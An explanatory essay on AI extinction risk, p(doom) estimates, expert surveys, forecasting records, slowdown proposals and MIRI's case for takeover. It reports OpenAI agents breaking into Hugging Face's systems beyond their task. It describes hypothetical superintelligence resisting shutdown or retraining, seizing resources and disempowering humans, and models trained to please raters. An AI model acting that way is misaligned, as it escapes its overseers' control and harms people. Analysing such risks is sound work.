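# Is AI extinction risk worth prioritising if development does not slow down? The positions and where they part

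## What p(doom) measures and what counts as a slowdown

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI systems, or people using them, cause human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. People who study advanced AI often give a single probability for such a catastrophe, which they call p(doom). Their published figures range from under 0.01% to over 99%. Most of these are overall estimates, so they already include a guess about whether governments or companies will slow AI development before the danger arrives. Someone deciding whether to work on the risk in a world that does not slow down needs the probability of catastrophe in that world, and some idea of how far effort can reduce it.

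The term p(doom) began as something of an in-joke. Tim Tyler, a programmer, seems to have used it first, in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum whose members had long argued about the dangers of AI. Newspapers picked it up in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and prominent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn about AI. Critics reasonably object that a p(doom) figure means little unless the speaker also names an outcome, a time frame and the assumptions behind it.

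### Outcomes and time horizons

"Doom" covers several outcomes. Extinction means that no humans survive. Existential catastrophe includes extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. Disempowerment means that humans survive but permanently lose control over their future. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain decisive control against human wishes, though not necessarily by killing everyone. A takeover could lead to extinction or disempowerment, but either could also happen without one. A terrorist group might in principle cause extinction with a pathogen designed using an AI model, and people could disempower themselves by gradually handing over decisions to AI systems that never seized control.

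Speakers often switch between these meanings without saying so. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. A statement by Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, is more careful than most. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend, and superintelligence means AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Christiano expects humanity to lose control permanently if it builds superintelligence without more robust alignment, and adds that in that case "most people could die", as quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. He is forecasting disempowerment, which might lead to mass death, on the condition that someone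 builds superintelligence.

Much of the public first heard these numbers that same month. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities (Business Today, 2026). In a post on X, reproduced in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

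Coxon's post passed 115 million views. Coxon told Axios that the resignation came two months before any of the researcher's equity would have vested (*Scoop*, 2026), which is hard to reconcile with the suspicion that the post was marketing for a company about to sell shares. Fortune (2026) counted the resignation as at least the fifth notable safety-related departure or mass statement since 2023, and said public backing from senior staff was one thing that set it apart.

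Coxon and Hubinger made different claims, though a reader of the coverage could easily miss this. Coxon's "by the end of the decade" leaves about four years, while Hubinger's "within the next decade" runs to 2036. Coxon's sentence contains no probability. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) gave Coxon's words as "kill us all in a decade", which more than doubles the horizon. The better-known p(doom) estimates also differ in what they claim, which is clear when each is listed with its outcome and conditions.

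| Person | Figure | Outcome | Horizon or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger (2026) | over 10% | AI kills all humans | within a decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | human extinction | none stated |
| Dario Amodei (2025) | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none stated |
| Paul Christiano (2023) | about 50% | humanity irreversibly damages its future | within ten years of building powerful AI |
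| Geoffrey Irving (2026) | 50% | "doom", not further defined | if someone creates superintelligence |
| The software engineer known as 15 (2026) | under 1% | human extinction | by 2100, allowing for human intervention |

Christiano's estimate was about 20%, rather than 50%, when the outcome was specifically an AI takeover. Hinton has also given two figures, but for the same question. His personal impression is above 50%, and his estimate after allowing for the views of others is 10–20%. He told CNN that anyone who offers such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess", which seems about right as a description of their precision. The numbers can still distinguish someone who thinks the risk is negligible from someone who thinks it overrides most other concerns. But the difference between 10% and 15% carries almost no information, especially when one speaker means extinction and the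 other means a very bad century.

### From company pacing to a treaty

"Slowdown" is about as vague a term as "doom". It means a deliberate reduction in the pace of frontier AI development, by agreement, law or company choice. That covers everything from a firm delaying its next model by a few weeks to an international treaty halting all work on superintelligence. Most of the best-known proposals of 2026 are nearer the mild end of that range.

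In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short open letter. They worried that automating AI research could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the research that produces more capable AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing such work, arguing that any company or country that slowed down alone would be at too great a disadvantage. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) stressed this distinction in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and collected statements that show how much disagreement it allowed. Dean Ball of OpenAI signed without knowing whether a slowdown would ever be necessary. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, signed because he believed survival requires one. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research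 Institute, which regards superintelligence as likely to kill everyone, thought the wording was far too soft.

Six weeks later Anthropic's chief executive went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must now slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because AI was helping to build AI, and that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while pursuing a task that did not call for it. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He said that pacing does not mean halting model training, and thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if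 developers spent it on alignment. Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within days and also distinguished pacing from stopping.

Amodei gave more detail in the November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlined a possible US law and called a full stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists the law's provisions: risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, independent testing with government power to block unsafe models, embedded evaluators, safety thresholds that a company must meet before it advances further, and a waiting period. A developer with a much stronger new model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one, so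 that people have time to study it first.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this absurdly short and supposes, as an optimistic case, that six more generations of models separate the take-off of self-improvement from a critical level of capability. On that supposition, the 14-day version would add 84 days. The legal version would add between 360 and 540 days, which is at least in the region of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. The real delay would probably be smaller in both cases, since older models could keep working on research during the wait.

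Häggström wants development to stop altogether, a demand with some political backing. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban companies from developing or deploying superintelligence, according to WLRN. The bill's definition includes systems that only match human cognitive performance, so the ban would cover less capable systems than the name suggests. The Frontier Act, which a bipartisan group of House members introduced in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk". By autumn 2025, more than 50,000 people had signed an open letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. The strongest form of slowdown would be a treaty that halts development, binds both the United States and China, and includes some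 means of checking compliance.

### What is in force in December 2026

No law, treaty or industry-wide agreement currently slows frontier AI development, but individual companies have taken some steps. Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model from November to January and may extend the delay, though its smaller-scale research continues, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development in the summer, after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's 30 November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Google has kept going. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four frontier models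 in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November.

The nearest thing to a common commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September. They agreed on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes, and these controls can make development safer without slowing it. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin writes that an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which Wiblin expects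 to be pretty hard at present levels of concern.

A company that delays its own model for six weeks has slowed down, but the frontier can still advance without it, since Freedom Bunker relays Amodei's remark that the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. For estimating risk, it is therefore useful to count only a slowdown that holds back all the leading developers at once, and no such slowdown exists today.

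### The risk if nobody slows down

Let D stand for catastrophe and S for a slowdown of that kind. A vertical bar means "given that", so P(D|not S) is the probability of catastrophe given that no slowdown happens: the no-slowdown risk. The law of total probability connects it to the headline figure:

P(D) = P(S) × P(D|S) + P(not S) × P(D|not S)

Suppose a forecaster sees a 60% chance of a slowdown, and puts the risk at 4% if there is one and 19% if there isn't. The overall risk is then 0.60 × 0.04 + 0.40 × 0.19 = 0.024 + 0.076 = 0.10. This forecaster would give a p(doom) of 10%, but thinks the risk is nearly twice that if development does not slow down.

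The gap between the headline figure and the no-slowdown risk grows with the forecaster's confidence that a slowdown is coming. If the headline figure is 10% and the risk under a slowdown is 4%, the no-slowdown risk is 11.5% when the chance of a slowdown is 20%, and 64% when it is 90%. Two people can thus agree on 10% and differ by a factor of more than five on the risk without a slowdown. The under 1% figure given by the engineer known as 15 rests explicitly on the expectation that humanity will always find ways to intervene, so it does not apply to a world where one important kind of intervention fails to happen. Some people think catastrophe is impossible for technical reasons, or that a slowdown would only postpone it. For them the two conditional risks are equal, so the headline figure is also the no-slowdown risk. Public estimates seldom include a separate figure for the chance of a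 slowdown, and without one, readers cannot calculate the no-slowdown risk from the headline figure.

The difference between the conditional risks, 15 percentage points in the example, is easy to misread as the benefit of slowing down. Governments might agree to a slowdown only after a frightening accident. Slowdowns would then happen only in worlds where AI had already turned out to be dangerous, and the comparison would understate the benefit. It would overstate the benefit if the worlds that manage to coordinate are also better governed and safer for that reason.

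Whether to spend money and careers on reducing the no-slowdown risk depends on both the size of that risk and its tractability, meaning how much a given amount of effort would reduce it. Suppose a research programme would cut the invented forecaster's no-slowdown risk from 19% to 17%. That is a cut of two percentage points if there is no slowdown, and 0.8 points overall, because the forecaster gives no slowdown a 40% chance. Someone who puts the no-slowdown risk at 95% but thinks research could cut it by only a tenth of a point has less reason to fund the programme than someone who puts it at 5% and thinks research could cut it to 3%. A very high estimate can even become an argument for abandoning technical work and putting all effort into stopping development.

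Amodei's case for building AI carefully depends on optimism that the risk can be reduced. In the November essay he holds that people can make the risks very small with the right choices, and he rejects the view that AI development is a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (again as thezvi) replies that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and never explains why he believes Anthropic can build AI systems safely or would notice in time if it could not.

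## How estimates are distributed among experts, forecasters and the public

In surveys since 2022, the typical estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe has ranged from 0.38%, among people with a record of good forecasts, to around 70%, among people who had just heard a talk on why AI is likely to kill everyone. The median among AI researchers was 10% in the latest large survey. Hardly any of the surveys covered the risk without a slowdown.

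### Superforecasters and AI researchers

The lowest estimate comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the 169 participants as experts in fields relevant to existential risk and "superforecasters", who had a track record of accurate short-term predictions. After the participants debated, the median superforecaster's final estimate was a 0.38% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert's was 3%, about eight times as much. Individual estimates within each group differed by far more than that.

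Surveys of AI researchers usually ask about a wider outcome than extinction. The best known are a series that the research group AI Impacts began in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports the October 2023 round, which was answered by 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, 15% of those contacted. Later writers tend to quote a single figure from that round. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, gives a mean of 14.4%, which comes from one of four questions about extreme outcomes. Only 655 people answered that question.

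| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming it exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

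The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. The 100-year limit made little difference to the answers, which suggests that researchers either placed most of the risk within this century or paid little attention to the limit.

Researchers' median estimate of the chance that inability to control AI would cause extinction or disempowerment was twice their median for AI advances causing it in any way. The narrower outcome can't be more likely, since it is included in the broader one. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each person one of the three extinction questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. A few words evidently doubled the median, probably because naming a mechanism made the catastrophe easier to picture.

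The same problem affects their timelines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that in the 2023 round, the median date for human-level AI differed by more than 69 years depending on whether the question mentioned tasks or the full automation of labour.

AI Impacts repeated its survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report in the Hungarian financial press, the organisers emailed 19,874 researchers, had a response rate of about 10% and analysed 1,580 responses. On the general question, the first in the table, the median had doubled to 10% and the mean had risen to 18.3%. Across all three extinction questions, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*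 reports quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25%, so estimates within the middle half of respondents still differ by up to a factor of 25.

These answers were already old when they were published. The researchers gave them before AI began to speed up AI research so noticeably, and before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Opinion may have moved since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, 35% of respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster. The two surveys asked different questions, so this is weak evidence of a trend, and a preference for slowing down isn't an estimate of risk.

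### The public, security professionals and economists

Members of the public can sound far more alarmed than researchers, depending on how they are asked. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought the same of AI becoming too advanced for humans to control (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). But when the organisers of the 2022 tournament asked a sample of the public for a percentage, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%.

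Three years of AI progress might explain some of that difference, but the form of the question probably explains more. A person who ticks "somewhat likely" may be expressing worry without meaning that the odds are better than even. Percentage estimates also depend on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI varied by nearly six orders of magnitude with the form of the question. The estimates were much lower when the question included example odds of other rare events.

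Other surveys use the word "catastrophe" for events well short of extinction. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* covers 111 national security professionals, who answered between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 40% saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million people or more by 2050. Ten million is roughly 0.1% of humanity, so this result is weak evidence of how likely they thought extinction was. Their answers on loss of control are more relevant, as 33% expected AI to be operating beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the project and was a partner in it. The respondents were informed but not representative of the security establishment, since 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy.

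*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) set an even lower threshold for catastrophe. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts rate risks anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their ratings. Its 272 experts went through three rounds in late 2025 and judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so a person could agree with all these ratings and still have a p(doom) near zero.

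Economists barely feature in this literature. *AI Risks* (Clark Center Forum, September 2026), a column from a centre that regularly polls economists, opens with p(doom) but gives no estimate of extinction risk. It then discusses whether overvalued companies and enormous investment in AI endanger the wider economy through a financial crash.

### Estimates that assume no slowdown

Respondents in the 2022 tournament, both AI Impacts rounds, the YouGov poll and the national security survey said what they expected to happen. They were not asked to assume that development would continue without a deliberate slowdown. Some may therefore have given low answers because they expected governments to restrict AI in time.

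A comment beneath Hanania's essay argues that it is a mistake to cite these forecasts as a reason not to regulate, because they may already factor in the chance of a slowdown. For example, a researcher who gave the 2023 median estimate of 5% might think a slowdown is 80% likely and would reduce the risk to 1%, which implies a 21% risk without one. If the researcher never considered a slowdown, their estimate of the risk without one is 5%. The survey answers don't show which of these a researcher had in mind.

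There is some evidence that estimates depend on what experts assume people will do about the risks. The Delphi experts' main ratings described the next five years without further safeguards, as NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* explains. When the experts instead assumed that people took cost-effective measures against each risk, the number of risks rated above 10% fell from 18 to five, though all 24 stayed above 5%. This evidence is limited because safeguards are different from a slowdown and catastrophe here had that very low bar.

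Kestin and Soares (2026) come closest to asking about the risk if AI development does not slow down. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, they took the general AI Impacts question and told respondents to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". The respondents were attending a talk at Harvard in March 2026 by Soares, whose book is called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. About 180 people came, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after the talk. The median answer among those 89 rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

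The rise in the median overstates the change, because respondents chose from seven broad ranges. Using the midpoint of each range, the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people did not change their answer. More seriously, people who spend an evening on a book with that title are likely to be worried already. Kestin and Soares accept that the added assumption may have pushed estimates up, but every respondent saw it, so nobody can separate its effect from that of the unusual audience. The wording rules out only outside intervention, so respondents could still expect companies to slow down by choice. A better test would give the assumption to a random half of a large sample of researchers and compare the two halves' estimates.

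A few individuals have estimated the risk specifically for the case where development does not slow down, though these are personal views. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of extinction at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, a figure that appears in the notes to Klainerman (2026), *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*.

### Selection, money and familiarity

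A February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders found a median estimate of 25%. High estimates are to be expected from people who work on AI safety, because those who think the risk is negligible rarely make a career of preventing it. Selection bias also affects the series of filmed interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research released this autumn. Palisade approached current and former staff of leading AI companies through its own contacts, and people with something to say were the most likely to agree. It admits that safety teams make up a disproportionate share of the group, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the series. The interviews are good evidence that some insiders are frightened, but they can't show what proportion are.

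Selection could also tilt samples of researchers who publish at AI conferences towards optimism, because people who expect AI to end in disaster may avoid a career in building it. The AI Impacts samples probably also include too few people from the frontier companies, which now publish less at the conferences from which the organisers draw their lists, and this might matter quite a lot. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. Company staff may know something that outsiders don't, or people who believe in explosive growth may be keener to join the companies.

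Financial interest is a common reason for dismissing AI companies' warnings. It is a good reason to discount a company's announcements, but it does not explain the whole distribution of estimates well. The Clark Center column mentions the suspicion that AI companies talk up the power of their technology before selling shares, and Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade that viewers should be suspicious because the company pays her. But an employee with shares also has a reason to play down the danger, because alarm invites regulation, and Coxon gave up equity by leaving Anthropic when he did. A share sale also cannot explain why a broad sample of conference authors, few of them frontier employees, gave a median of 10% in 2024.

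Another possible explanation is that sceptics haven't studied the arguments. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in AI, about 10% of those invited. He asked whether they agreed with various statements, but did not ask for probabilities or set any condition about a slowdown. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

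People who knew the safety literature were more worried. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

The evidence that learning about AI safety makes people more worried seems weak. In Field's study, the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to learn the vocabulary. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship programme that also funded the study. When Field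 gave participants short passages to read, including one by the AI scientist Stuart Russell on alignment, their opinions barely changed.

The Harvard results don't fit his explanation well either. Before the talk, familiarity with the arguments had no significant relation to the risk people estimated. Afterwards, 60% of those who had known only a little gave a higher estimate. None of the ten self-described experts gave a higher estimate, and two gave a lower one. Ten people are too few to show much about experts, but a single persuasive talk seems to change newcomers' estimates most, which is a reason to be careful with polls taken when headlines are alarming.

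Field's results also show the limits of asking people whether they agree with statements about risk. In his sample, 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% said such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth apparently agreed with both. Someone whose p(doom) is 2% could consistently hold both views if they often read that it should be 50%.

### Forecasting records

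Nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction, so forecasters are usually judged on their predictions of AI progress instead. By October 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and domain experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025. AI reached that level that month. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they did not underestimate progress in all technology.

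In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. Researchers in the December 2024 AI Impacts survey expected AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

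Some forecasts were closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Among the benchmarks it reviewed, forecasters missed by the most on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median forecast was 62% and models scored 82%. The very large errors seem to have come from forecasts made further ahead, or before it was clear that the faster trend of 2024 would last.

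Forecasters have been raising their expectations, but AI keeps catching up with them. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median forecast was about three and a half hours among both experts and superforecasters. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, the independent evaluator METR published a result of three hours and six minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

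Assuming that general AI arrives this century, the same panel's median expert expected it in 2050 and its median superforecaster in 2047. The definition was demanding, requiring AI to outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of human labour. These dates matter for reading low estimates, because a forecaster who expects such systems in 2050 is also allowing governments more than two decades to react.

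In the tournament, accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with views on long-run risk, so the data do not support the conclusion that people who were right about AI capabilities must also be right about extinction risk. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, since the superforecasters' errors on AI were only part of the score. Hanania argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that the people who predicted rapid improvement in AI have clearly been right, but that the radical effects on growth and jobs have yet to appear. Todd also expected little effect on GDP and employment by now, and was right.

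The records undermine low estimates of extinction risk that rested on very capable AI being far off. A superforecaster who gave 0.38% in 2022 mainly for that reason should now give a higher number, unless something else has changed. The median superforecaster gave only a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of artificial general intelligence by 2030, and that already looks much too low. But benchmark scores do not disprove the view of a forecaster who expected powerful AI and thought people would keep control of it.

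### Whether p(doom) can be a number

A more basic objection is that all these figures are guesses presented as measurements. Humanity has never gone extinct, so there is no frequency to count, and nobody would be left to score a correct forecast of extinction. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, whose author had put the risk from AI at 33%, gives bad incentives as one possible reason to doubt the tournament's low numbers. A small change of wording also doubled a median, so respondents may not have had any probability in mind before they were asked. Hanania argues that the spread of answers shows the field can't agree on anything, which leaves an outsider with no consensus to trust.

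The usual reply is that decisions need some estimate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* accepts that nobody has access to an objective probability of doom, but argues that expert judgements are still important inputs to priorities and policy. Decisions imply an estimate even when nobody gives a number. A government that rejects a measure that would halve the risk is acting as if that reduction is not worth the measure's downsides. Critics have a harder time examining this implied estimate if nobody states it.

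The reply is convincing, but it justifies only rough numbers. In another comment on Hanania's first essay, a reader points out that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same response, which is to reduce the risk by a few orders of magnitude. That is right for many decisions, and for those the difference between the 2023 and 2024 medians hardly matters. The surveys are more informative about whether experts consider the risk negligible, and a large share of the people who know the technology best do not regard catastrophe as a remote possibility.

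In the tournament, the median forecast on the resolved questions was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's, because people's separate mistakes partly cancelled out. Taking the median does not remove mistakes that most people share. If many researchers assume, without saying so, that governments will act in time, even the median of a thousand answers will reflect that assumption.

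## The case that catastrophe is likely unless development stops

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think the risk of extinction is close to 100% if AI development does not slow down. The central prediction of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding (quoted in full in *IABIED Book Review*). According to MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), a shorter statement of the same case, the institute's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless there is an aggressive near-term policy response.

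That condition makes the figure one of the few public estimates of the risk if development does not slow down. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, describes the institute's position as "conditional doom, but also conditional hope". MIRI is less sure about dates. In 2025 it would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and said it would be moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away.

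### From training to takeover

AI companies are trying to build systems that can run long engineering projects. Such a system has to keep changing its plans when something goes wrong, and MIRI holds that this is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. Its example is the chess program Stockfish, which changes tactics whenever an opponent blocks it but keeps playing to win. A goal in this sense is only an outcome that a system persistently steers towards, so a system can have one without having feelings. Companies now build agents to work through long tasks on their own, and OpenAI's agents have broken into another company's systems while working on one. This weakens sceptics' earlier reply that chatbots showed little sign of pursuing anything.

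Developers set up a training process that adjusts a neural network until its outputs score well, rather than writing these goals into the system. The process can reward only what the network does, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour. Harms quotes an example from the book's online material, in which developers train an AI to paint a barn red. The AI might come to prefer red barns, but it might instead prefer bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks from the owner. Any of these preferences would get the barn painted, so a perfect record in training would not show which one the AI had.

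The difference starts to matter when conditions change. Natural selection favoured humans who left more descendants, and it gave them drives that usually led to descendants, such as a taste for sweet and fatty food and a liking for sex. People later invented junk food and contraception, which let them satisfy those drives without leaving more descendants. Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar from AI. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, they predict that a sufficiently capable system would pursue something that looks pointless to us, and that our extinction would be a side effect.

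Developers try to correct unwanted behaviour, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. MIRI objects that this stops working once a system proposes plans too complicated for people to judge. Harms adds that RLHF teaches a model to please its raters even when they are wrong, so slaveholders who used it would have produced an AI that argued for slavery.

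The next step in the argument is instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more energy, materials and computing power, and harder to achieve after being switched off or retrained. MIRI describes several ways this could kill everyone. A superintelligence might take resources that people need to live, or remove people because they could build a rival superintelligence. It might also build industry so fast that waste heat makes the planet uninhabitable. Some economists' reasoning suggests a more peaceful outcome, since even a party that is better at everything can gain by trading with a weaker one. MIRI replies that the stronger party has less reason to trade when it can gain more by using force or replacing the weaker one, just as people did not keep trading with horses after they had cars.

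The claim that resources and survival are useful needs few assumptions and holds up well, but it does not show that every system would fight for them. Harms, whose own research aims at AI that has little ambition and accepts correction, allows that such systems may be possible. The disagreement is about whether companies will learn to build them in time, and whether companies would want to, given that customers pay for agents that get things done.

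MIRI then argues that humanity would lose a conflict with a superintelligence. As a lower bound on its abilities, MIRI imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than ordinary people, which gives them about 200 years of thinking every week. MIRI concedes that physical experiments would still take time, but it expects a superintelligence to avoid much of this delay by planning carefully, running simulations and using microscopic machines or engineered organisms that work far faster than human-sized equipment. Yudkowsky and Soares tell a detailed story of extinction in the book, but their *Resources for Part II* stresses that the story "isn't a prediction".

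This step supports the claim of disempowerment better than the claim of extinction. Nobody has shown that it is possible to kill everyone with few resources, and thinking faster does not by itself make it possible. But a superintelligence would not need that ability to take control. Harms mentions robots with guns, economic competition, and persuasion good enough that people hand over power. If a system outperforms the best humans at strategy, science and persuasion, it is hard to see what would reliably keep people in charge if that conflicted with its goals.

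### Only one attempt

Engineers usually make new technology safe by letting it fail and then fixing it. Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that this will not work for superintelligence, because failure on the first really dangerous try is fatal. The supplement's *A Closer Look at Before and After* explains that developers can test AI and survive their mistakes only until it is able to kill everyone. After that, methods developed on systems that had no chance of taking power have to work on systems that do.

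Its analogy is a plan to make a co-worker called Bob dictator of a country. You might first test Bob by making him the pretend dictator of a town, but he would know that the townspeople were watching and could still throw him out. Good behaviour there would reveal little about what he would do with an army. Developers could try to trick an AI into believing that it had an opportunity to take over, but this would test only an AI weak enough to fall for the trick.

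Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (May 2026) draws on the history of space probes. Engineers had sensibly designed Viking 1, which landed on Mars in the 1970s, to receive software updates by radio. In November 1982 an update meant to protect the battery overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive updates, including one to fix the mistake. NASA lost another probe, Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit, probably because fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked and built up over an 11-month flight. NASA understood the relevant physics and chemistry thoroughly, whereas AI developers understand far less about what happens inside their models.

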